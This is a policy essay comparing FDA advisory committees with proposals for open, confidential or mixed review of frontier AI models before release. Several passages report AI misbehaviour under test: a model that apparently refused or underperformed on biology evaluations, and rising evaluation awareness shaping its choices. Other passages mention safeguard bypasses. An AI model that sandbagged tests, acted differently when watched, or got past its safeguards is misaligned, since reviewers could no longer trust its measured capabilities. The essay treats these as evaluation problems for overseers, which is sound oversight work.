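People have proposed an "FDA for AI" since at least 2017. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. He also wanted independent experts to audit each model against the agency's safety standards.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed licensing as one way to enforce such standards. They recommended that developers have outside experts examine their models, partly to make the companies more accountable to the public interest. But their proposals on disclosure were mainly about what regulators should be able to see. An expert can examine a model and report to a regulator without the public hearing the argument.

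Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval process, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that no model had reached when Salvador wrote. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials would check the results and decide. Regulators would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments.

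Salvador wants public comment on the requirements to help find risks the regulator has missed. He notes that comments on the 2022 US export controls for computer chips exposed several loopholes, which the government cited when it revised the rules a year later. But his approval steps for individual models do not include a public hearing. An outsider could argue about how much help with a pathogen is too much, but could not challenge a developer's claim that its new model stays below that limit.

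The scheme protects proprietary information, which the developer would mark in its application. Salvador also suggests that the regulator build up private tests and not tell developers which experiments it will repeat. He worries that a company that knew which results the agency would check could report those accurately and misreport the rest. A public hearing that described every planned check in advance would give companies that information.

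The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss an FDA for AI, and many of them concluded that the answer was no, "at least not in that exact form". The institute admires the FDA for the information that companies have to produce. Companies give the agency large amounts of internal documentation, the agency turns it into something the public can read, and FDA scientists publish their own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's.

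It calls for similar documentation for AI, including a record of the data used to train the base models that other products depend on. It also suggests rules to stop an agency's leaders from using secrecy to avoid second-guessing. But it doesn't specify how much of a company's own paperwork to publish. Startups in particular may fear that larger rivals will learn about products still in development. One option is to release only what outsiders need to check the conclusions, much as the FDA publishes summaries of trial data and withholds the raw data.

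The plan gives advisory committees a modest role. An agency could use them for help with standards, rules and guidance, and to hear from the communities most at risk from AI systems. AI Now Institute says it would be difficult to review a general-purpose model as the FDA reviews a drug, because nobody knows all the uses people will find for it. The committee that reviewed Moderna's vaccine, by contrast, had to consider one product, one disease and two age groups.

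Salvador accepts that this is a serious problem, citing Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who argue that approval regulation relies on large samples and well-defined risks and that AI lacks both. The FDA's advisers had data from a trial with more than 40,000 participants, while a committee reviewing an AI model might have to interpret a few specialists' judgments of the model's answers about a pathogen. Without agreed standards of evidence, a hearing could easily become a clash of opinions. But an agency gains most from outside experts when its own staff do not know how to interpret the results.

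Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics of licensing quoted by the AI Now Institute, reject the whole approach and warn that an FDA-style regime would lead to technological stagnation.

### The case against meetings on single products

Tidmarsh told a meeting of health care product makers in September 2025 that he would like to get away from having experts examine and vote on individual drugs. He said the expert meetings were "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA", and the eleven-week redaction timetable supports that claim.

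He wanted to spend that time on questions that affect many companies. For example, he thought the FDA would learn more about treating Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle, by asking a committee which outcomes trials should measure than by having it vote on one drug. If the committee settled that question, its advice could guide every company working on the disease. AI Now Institute suggests a similar role for committees in AI, advising on standards. But agreement on what to measure does not show whether a particular company measured it properly or whether its result is convincing.

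Tidmarsh thought single-drug meetings were useful mainly because they let the public see how the FDA works, and he thought the newly published rejection letters did this too. He did not answer Califf's point that the staff also learn from the discussion.

Another official criticized advisory committees more harshly. In March 2026 the administration held a press call in which a senior FDA official, speaking anonymously, criticized UniQure's treatment for Huntington's disease. UniQure had announced that the treatment dramatically slowed the disease in a trial, but the FDA was not convinced. Asked about handling the dispute this way, the official called advisory committees "costly" and "slow", Lawrence reported. He also said that the experts "do not do their homework" and that some may have conflicts of interest.

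Fernandez Lynch replied that the official should either give his reasons under his own name or say nothing, and that a committee meeting would have been the best way to handle the disagreement. The press call was also a form of publication, but a company or patient cannot easily answer an unnamed critic.

Advisory committee meetings are expensive for companies, but some companies still want them. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, said that industry leaders had complained about the time and money they take. Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for short-sightedness in children, spent millions of dollars on consultants, mock meetings and other preparations for a committee meeting planned for September 2025. The FDA cancelled the meeting in August and rejected the product in October. The company's president objected to losing the hearing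 after paying to prepare for it. Several other companies have publicly asked for meetings.

The complaint about conflicts of interest has some support. At some meetings, more than half of the patient and consumer representatives had connections to organizations with active industry ties, according to RAPS's *Study: Patient, consumer reps at FDA adcomms increasingly hold ties to pharma-backed advocacy groups*. One of the main reasons for having these representatives is to speak for people other than the manufacturer, and such connections can weaken that role.

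Richard Pazdur, who worked at the FDA for 26 years and led its drug center for less than a month before leaving in December 2025, would keep the meetings but improve them. He told Lawrence that the agency should simplify the briefing documents and require fuller disclosures from speakers. He left after concluding that politics had begun to interfere with the agency's scientific work, and he thinks such pressure makes open meetings more necessary.

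### Rejection letters and system cards

When the FDA declines to approve a product, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. Outsiders used to need a FOIA request to get one. In September 2025 the agency published 89 letters, and officials said they would release new ones as they sent them. Several of the people who disagreed with Tidmarsh about meetings praised this policy.

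The letters cover every application the FDA declines to approve, whereas only some applications go to a committee. For approvals, a 2007 law already required the agency to publish its analysis, which is why the clinical review of Moderna's vaccine is public. An outsider can therefore learn the agency's reasons for either decision, even if no committee met.

AI developers publish something similar, usually called a system card, when they release a model. It describes the tests the company ran, the results and the safeguards it added. A system card, too, explains a decision already made, but it comes from the company that wants to sell the product.

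| | FDA committee meeting | FDA rejection letter | AI system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the public gets it | Before the decision | After the decision | Usually at release |
| Who gives the reasons | The sponsor, FDA reviewers and outside experts | The FDA | The developer |
| Who decides | The FDA | The FDA | The developer |
| Chance to object first | Yes, in writing or at the hearing | No, but the company can reapply | No |

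Tidmarsh's argument is weaker for AI than for drugs. A rejection letter can partly replace a meeting because FDA scientists have examined the company's evidence and found it inadequate, but no agency writes such a letter to an AI developer. Even when a system card reports bad results, the developer has chosen the tests and decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. AI Now Institute makes the same complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It says the companies that run these tests decide what to measure and how.

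A developer that withholds a model also has no general duty to explain why. Its reasons could be as useful to other companies as an FDA rejection letter is to a drug maker, since they would show what kind of result led an experienced developer to withhold a model.

Deramiocel, made by Capricor Therapeutics, is a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. FDA staff had planned a committee meeting on it for July 2025, but Vinay Prasad, then head of the center for biological products, canceled the meeting. The agency rejected the therapy that month and later published its rejection letter, and Capricor published a reply. Readers could compare the two, but no independent experts questioned either side. Ramachandran thought the committee could have worked through the risks and benefits in a calmer and less political atmosphere.

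The FDA agreed to review a revised application and took it to a committee on 29 July 2026. By then Capricor had reported that a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, had met its main goals. FDA scientists were skeptical of the data, and the members voted 9–3 that the results did not amount to substantial evidence of effectiveness. Fidler (2026), in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*, called the meeting contentious, whereas Ramachandran had hoped for a calm discussion. The vote showed that most of the outside experts shared the agency's doubts and that three did not, which an exchange of letters could not have shown. It does not suggest that a hearing in 2025 would have saved the application.

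### How the meetings declined

Lawrence counted 29 FDA advisory committee meetings in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Meetings on drugs fell by 72% in 2025, according to Genevieve Kanter, a professor of public policy at the University of Southern California. Kanter told KFF Health News that people had thought the postponements were a temporary effect of the new administration and its staff cuts, so Tidmarsh's remarks came as a complete surprise. She said one theory was that officials wanted to concentrate power and avoid answering to outside experts or the public.

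The decline began before Tidmarsh arrived. In February 2025 the FDA canceled a meeting on flu vaccines, and in April the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to organize committee meetings. That month Marty Makary, commissioner from spring 2025 until he resigned in 2026, moved to limit drug company employees' role in committees. Kristina Capiak, a management consultant, told BioSpace that the stricter approach to conflicts of interest may have deprived the agency of expertise when it was already short of staff. So it is hard to say how much of the decline was deliberate and how much happened because the agency had lost people it needed.

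The drug center's leadership also kept changing, with five directors in 2025. Agency officials told Lawrence that the first two supported advisory committees, Tidmarsh opposed them and Pazdur favored them. Tracy Beth Høeg, who followed Pazdur and was still acting director in April 2026, was skeptical of them. Makary himself had argued the opposite before taking office. In early 2022 he called it "a slap in the face to science" that the FDA had approved COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee.

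In July 2025 an FDA advisory committee voted 10–1 that two companies had not shown that Rexulti, an antipsychotic, worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA rejected that use in September. No committee considered another drug application until 30 April 2026, when the cancer advisers reviewed two AstraZeneca drugs. The vaccine advisers did meet during those nine months, in October 2025 and March 2026, to choose strains for the coming seasons' vaccines.

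### The expert panels

While the committees met less often, Makary held public events that he called expert panels. In July 2025, one discussed hormone therapy for menopause, which carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. According to Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research and attended, Makary had wanted the warning removed and the panel was full of people who agreed with him. She said the agency called the event hastily and gave the public no chance to review materials or comment.

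In November 2025 the FDA announced that it was asking manufacturers to remove the boxed warnings. Makary said the change was "based on" the panel.

C. Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, argue that the FDA's recent expert panels may violate the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Their article, described in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026), compares the panels with advisory committees. Unlike committee members, the panelists each appeared once, gave short talks and were not screened for conflicts of interest. Nobody asked the hormone therapy panelists to deliberate or reach a joint recommendation.

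FACA applies when an agency seeks advice from an outside group, but a federal appeals court held in 1993 that a group counts as an advisory committee only when the agency asks it for advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". According to the FDA's website, individuals on a panel may offer recommendations. Daval and Kesselheim think the agency may have chosen this wording to stay outside FACA. They argue that a court might still decide that the law covers the panels, because the panels look like committees and give the agency's decisions some of the same legitimacy.

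They argue separately about the committees that did not meet. The law requires the FDA to convene advisers on new drugs "regularly and at appropriate intervals", which they take to mean it cannot simply stop holding meetings. A court might be able to order the agency to hold the minimum number.

Kanter, who had no part in the article, told Craven that people who follow the FDA generally agree that the panels are probably unlawful, but she doubted that anyone has enough at stake to sue. She said a successful lawsuit might force the panels to follow the rules on openness and conflicts of interest, but the agency could still use the panels to justify policies it had already chosen.

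The panels show how easily an agency can satisfy a loose requirement for public expert advice. If an AI law required only that a regulator consult outside experts in public, the regulator could invite six people who agree with it, stream their talks and release its decision the next day. To get the kind of hearing Lurie describes, the law would also have to require a specific question, published evidence, screened members and a joint answer before the decision.

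### The partial return in 2026

Rob Albarano, a partner at the consulting firm where Capiak works, told BioSpace that the April 2026 meeting was a restart "in a narrow sense." He wanted to see the meetings continue before calling it a return, since the agency's leaders were still skeptical and its pool of independent experts was small. More meetings followed, including those on Moderna's vaccine, Capricor's therapy and Galleri.

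A July meeting on peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote, was less reassuring. The FDA had barred specialized pharmacies from making four of them three years earlier because of safety concerns, but health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had since embraced them. Narrow majorities of the panel recommended allowing all four, although nobody had rigorously tested them for their proposed uses, as Fidler reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026). The vote was 8–6 with one abstention for two of them, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*.

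Zuckerman had warned in March that meetings would be pointless if officials had already made up their minds and filled the committees with people who thought alike. Three agency officials had told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, which career staff used to do. The peptide votes do not prove that Zuckerman's warning came true, and the two-vote majority suggests that members really disagreed. Still, the return of public meetings does not by itself show that the committees are independent.

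The recruitment drive that the FDA announced on 30 September 2026 could help with the shortage of experts. The agency issued one call for voting scientific and technical members and another for consumer representatives. Kyle Diamantas, acting commissioner since May, praised the committees for their "rigorous scrutiny", in a very different tone from the anonymous official in March. In the announcement, the FDA made no promise about how many meetings it would hold or which products it would bring to them.

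Two months later Diamantas was leaving the agency. The White House had withdrawn its nominee for permanent commissioner, Heidi Overton, in November, and Kennedy named Sara Brenner the next acting head on 30 November, Gardner reported. The number of meetings will depend on the heads of the FDA's centers as well as on Brenner, since a center head, Prasad, canceled the 2025 meeting on Capricor's therapy.

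## The case for confidential review of AI models by cleared experts

The FDA reviews most drugs in private and publishes its reasons afterwards. Supporters of confidential AI review want a similar process that discloses less. Government specialists and outside experts with security clearances would examine each model before release, and only they and the developer would see the full results. A clearance is government permission to see classified information, granted after a background check.

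### Why keep the public out

The main argument for confidential review is that a rate of redaction errors acceptable at the FDA might be far too high for AI. If the FDA fails to redact a trade secret, one company loses money, but a leaked method for shutting down hospital computers could hurt anyone.

A live meeting is riskier than a redacted document because nobody can check a question before the audience hears it. Suppose a model gave good advice on every step of making a toxin except purifying it. A committee member who asked why it failed there would tell viewers which step to look up elsewhere. Reviewers in a closed room can pursue the question, though experts may often be able to explain a decision without revealing such details.

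Reviewers may also need facts the government keeps secret. For example, intelligence agencies may know that a terrorist group has a dangerous bacterium but lacks one laboratory skill. A model that teaches that skill would be more dangerous than its test score suggests. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants reviewers to consult the intelligence agencies for this reason.

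Testing can also create new secrets. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset. They expect AI examinations to do so quickly. For example, if a tester found that a model could break into a common type of router, foreign spies would want that finding.

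Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), and his colleagues add that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for espionage. That risk is a reason to use secure buildings and cleared staff, but also a reason to worry about a confidential system, because it would collect so many secrets in one place.

The FDA's eleven-week redaction timetable is also too long for the AI reviews now being proposed. Under both Hassabis's proposal and the White House's current plan, reviewers would have a model for up to 30 days, so they would have to shorten the timetable drastically or delay the release.

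Supporters also expect testers to speak more freely in private. FDA advisers do disagree with companies in public, as they did over Capricor's therapy. But an AI tester often needs the developer's permission to examine its next model, and may hesitate to criticize the company in front of reporters. The tester still needs that permission when the review is private, so closing the meeting removes only part of the pressure.

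### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for the federal government, mainly for cyber and biological risks. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

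The agreements are voluntary. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers currently decide for each release whether to let outsiders test the model, and the testing is done under nondisclosure agreements. CAISI's testers and the developer see the results. The testers can warn the developer about a model but cannot forbid its release, and there is no hearing where anyone else could object. The public learns whatever CAISI or the developer chooses to publish, for example in the model's system card.

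An FDA committee cannot block a product either, but critics can cite its public vote, as they did over Aduhelm. A developer can ignore a private warning from CAISI without public embarrassment unless somebody leaks the warning.

Two developers have proposed stronger versions. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Eight days later, Anthropic published a plan that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed testing. Reviewers' private objections could then stop a release, although the public might still not hear them.

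Either plan would need a larger CAISI. Its budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too little to assess models systematically. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

### The White House plan

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and set a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, an electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold.

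The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose which organizations get this early access, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

Officials completed a more detailed framework around 1 August and previewed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. Much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources, whose accounts appear in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing for the text. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and even the developer's employees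 have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

In September, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it was still unclear who reviewed the models or how the government defined a covered model. One source said the government was essentially telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they made it.

The court case has produced little information. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government handed over 132 pages in September, nearly all of them redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds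 All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the records.

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal communications |
| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
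| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

The government's commercial claim is that it derived the names of the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, and the FDA normally withholds customer lists too. But the FDA publishes the rules for its reviews, including those for closing a meeting. The danger of releasing a working cyberattack does not explain why the public can't read the procedure for submitting a model.

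In August, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the material was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That statement is also hard to reconcile with the national security claim, because FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

The NSA and the other agencies see the full test results and share them with developers "as appropriate". A developer can decline to take part, but the order provides no way to appeal the NSA director's decision. Outsiders have no role in the review, and the order doesn't require the government to tell them which models it has examined or what it found.

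### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators to work inside the companies that build frontier models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. An evaluator working there could test a model during training and see how employees use it before release. A reviewer who receives the finished model 30 days before release would miss most of that.

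The nonprofit METR already does some of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models before release, and it publishes findings. Hatheway notes that it also accepts computing credits from the developers it works with. In such arrangements, the evaluator and the company see the detailed results, and the public sees what their agreement allows the evaluator to publish. The company's managers can overrule the evaluator's objections unless a contract or law prevents it.

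A company can also end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. To prevent that, Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit money and access together for several years, including access to models that they use only internally.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would instead use private auditors licensed by the government and paid by the developers. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend or restrict the model. Sexton thinks private auditors could reduce political interference. But they might approve whatever their clients wanted, and would find it harder than a government agency to get classified information. He also points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it.

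### What a private review could publish

Sexton proposes a mandatory review that would draw on classified information but be "as transparent as practicable", so that the public can understand how reviewers reached a decision. A model that failed could not be released. He would accept either CAISI or licensed auditors as reviewers, but he doesn't list what they should publish.

Nguyen and colleagues make a more specific proposal, in which ratings would be unclassified, findings would be confidential to the developer, and details of what the model can do would be classified. The public might learn, for example, that a model is rated high for cyber risk. The developer would learn which safeguards failed, and only people with clearances would see the working attack. A small cleared group from the intelligence agencies would use its knowledge of threats to improve the tests but would not write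 them.

They want these levels in place before the first classified finding because, in their experience, secrecy spreads when nobody has defined its limits. The White House plan, for example, began with a June order that called for a classified set of tests, and by October the government was withholding the whole framework, partly on national security grounds.

Outsiders would still learn much less from a rating than from an FDA briefing document. A reader who sees only the word "high" cannot recalculate totals, the way readers of Moderna's document could, or tell whether the reviewers disagreed.

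### Who would notice a captured reviewer?

Critics argue that a private review could come to serve the companies it examines, or the narrow interests of the agencies that run it, without outsiders noticing. Hatheway doubts that a review conducted by intelligence officials and heavily influenced by large technology companies would be any better than leaving the decision to a few chief executives. She notes that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, rather than as an independent evaluator.

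Secret rules also favor the companies that have seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview of it. A startup could spend months building a model without knowing what reviewers would ask of it, while a larger rival planned around the rules. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

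The government's interests can also narrow the review. The tests in the June order concern cyberattacks, and the order does not mention biological weapons. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how little information outsiders may have for judging a government decision about AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control order, so the company suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Sexton, the order followed another company's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, rather than a systematic evaluation, and officials never explained what had changed to make the model safe. The administration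 was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Officials may have had a good security reason for the order, but the public could not tell whether they were acting on that reason or on a political grudge.

Defenders of private review answer that clearances, rotation and legislative oversight can substitute for public scrutiny. Clearances would let the government bring in skeptical outsiders without publishing anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) develops this idea because the NSA helps set the classified threshold and its director also decides which models cross it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, whose staff already do classified work, test each model and report whether the result was above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA director would still decide, but would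 have to do so with an outside assessment on file.

The memo estimates that these centers would need $30–75 million in the first year. Their money comes from the government, so a developer could not punish them for a bad result. But they depend on the security agencies that sponsor them, so they are better protected against capture by industry than against pressure from the government. Background checks help establish that reviewers can keep secrets, but do not show whether they would resist pressure from a sponsor.

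Rotation means replacing reviewers regularly so that none of them grows too close to a developer. Finding enough replacements is difficult because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Rotation could also make reviewers more lenient if they expect to work for a developer when their term ends. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers in evaluation, so that people do not treat the work as a step toward a company job.

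Members of Congress's intelligence committees already question intelligence officials in closed session and see classified material, and they could do the same for AI reviews. Unlike the reviewers, they answer to voters and can change the law or cut an agency's budget. But they need to know which decisions to ask about, and the June order does not require the NSA to report its decisions to Congress.

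## The case for an AI hearing with an open part and a closed part

An AI committee could hear most of the evidence in public and close the hearing only while members discuss hazardous details. No well-known proposal describes such a hearing in full, so the design below adapts the FDA's rules.

Some outside reviewers already work in a similar way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its conclusions and tried to mark where they depended on evidence the public could not see. A committee member would have to do much the same after a closed session, but in front of an audience.

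### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

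Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached it. CB-2 covers new weapons, and Anthropic defined it in the system card for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, as the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

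Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the new system card. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

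Other results supported Anthropic's decision. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but he wanted to know how high a score would have changed the answer.

### What the committee would vote on

The main question could be whether Anthropic had shown that Mythos 5.2 cannot replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon. This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA does with drug companies. A member who found the tests too weak to settle this would vote no, even if the model had done badly on them.

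A committee that voted only on this question would accept Anthropic's threshold, which the company changed in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. According to the same article, Anthropic accepts in its risk report that its models may give such people significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. In June, Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The committee could therefore vote under both wordings. If most members voted that the model met the old threshold but not the new one, the public would learn that the outcome depended on the change in wording.

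Members could vote separately on whether the safeguards on Fable and the vetting for Mythos are adequate for a model with these abilities. The question matters even if nobody thinks the model has crossed CB-2, because Anthropic also restricts access to some biology research below that threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced for someone trying to make a weapon. Members could also discuss, without voting, which bottlenecks, once reduced, should trigger stronger safeguards in the next model. This would also help answer Mowshowitz's question.

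### The papers and the closed annex

The developer's open paper could resemble a system card, with more detail on how the company reached its decision. The Mythos 5.1 card shows how much a company can publish. It includes the scale experts used to rate the model's help, which runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biology experts gave a median score of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a zero. At a hearing, committee members could ask all three why they disagreed.

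An independent reviewer would write a second paper, as FDA staff do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment also published on the website of a group called MCNAIR, shows what that paper might contain. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but noted that the conclusion depended heavily on subjective judgments from possibly fewer than ten experts.

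The reviewers also questioned a test in which the model had to analyze and design RNA sequences. The people it was compared with had two to three hours, while the model was allowed one million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources, so the model might have scored higher with a larger allowance. They could not check this from the published information. A reviewer at a hearing could rerun the test with more computing time and report the result.

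The reviewer should also check whether the model performed to its full ability. During testing for Mythos 5.1, even a version without safeguards sometimes refused biology tasks or underperformed on them. Mythos 5.2 may also notice more often that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from Anthropic's behavioral audit, the scores indicated that this awareness had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those audits do not measure skill in biology, so the figure is a reason to check, not evidence that Mythos 5.2 underperformed on biology tests.

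Anything too dangerous to include in the two papers would go in a closed annex. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) already has an unredacted internal version, which contains proprietary information, preliminary analyses, and information that could help threat actors. For Mythos 5.2, the papers might divide as follows.

| Subject | Open papers | Closed annex |
|---|---|---|
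| Threshold | Both wordings and the reasons for the change | Intelligence about who might exploit the model |
| Team exercise | Scenario type, number of teams, scores and general weaknesses | Any dangerous steps in the teams' reports, with the graders' notes on them |
| Expert testing | Ratings, scoring scale and disagreements | Conversations about specific weapons |
| Automated tests | Scores, human comparison and computing allowance | Test questions and correct answers that would help someone make a weapon |
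| Safeguards | What they block and how often they fail | Wording that gets past them |

The closed annex could be smaller than one might expect, because some tests use safer stand-ins for weapons work. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, for example, biologists planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. The committee could discuss much of that exercise in public.

The FDA's rules would need one change, because section 14.27 (on FindLaw) relies on the federal open-meetings law, which has no general exemption for dangerous information. That law does exempt properly classified information and anything another statute specifically protects. The government could classify the annex, or Congress could pass a narrow law protecting hazardous details in AI evaluations so that officials would not have to treat them as military secrets.

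### Inside the closed session

If the committee followed the FDA's rules for trade secrets, the closed part would include the voting members, the developer's presenters and a few agency staff. The independent reviewer could attend as a consultant, but an industry representative from a rival developer would have to leave. Everyone in the room would need a background check, although the FDA does not require one for hearing a trade secret.

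Members could use this time to find out why the reports scored so low for feasibility. If a plan failed only because one measurement was missing, a skilled team might supply it, and the low score would be less reassuring. Anthropic's conclusion would be stronger if the plan failed at several unrelated points that each needed a rare specialist to fix.

The committee would then return to the open session to give its advice and vote. Without naming a step or an organism, a member could say that the closed evidence showed several independent failures, or that the public paper made the model look weaker than it was. People watching could not verify such statements, but they would no longer have to rely only on the company's account.

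The FDA's model has no role for an opponent in the closed session. The independent reviewer may agree with the developer, as FDA staff largely did with Moderna. Critics who could speak only in the public hour would then be arguing against evidence they had never seen.

### How nuclear regulators let critics see security plans

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives critics a larger role. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests may be affected by a licensing decision, often neighbors of the plant, can ask for a hearing. They must raise a specific dispute and support it with facts or expert opinion. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, then hears the case.

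Some disputes involve safeguards information, such as a plan showing how guards would respond to an attack. This information is unclassified but could help someone attack a plant or steal nuclear material. Congress gave it separate legal protection in 1980, which is a precedent for a law on hazardous details in AI evaluations.

The NRC's rules (10 CFR 2.336) let a board order the release of safeguards information to a challenger who needs it to argue the case. The challenger must first pass an FBI criminal-record check and a background check for trustworthiness, and can appeal an NRC denial. The board can issue a protective order limiting how the recipient uses the information, and anyone who violates the order may face a fine or prosecution.

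The NRC also has rules for classified evidence. Section 2.910 requires a party that introduces such evidence to give the other parties an unclassified statement of its contents that is as accurate and complete as possible. The other parties can suggest changes, and the board decides whether the statement can replace the original. An AI committee could copy this step by having the developer's opponent check the public summary of each closed presentation.

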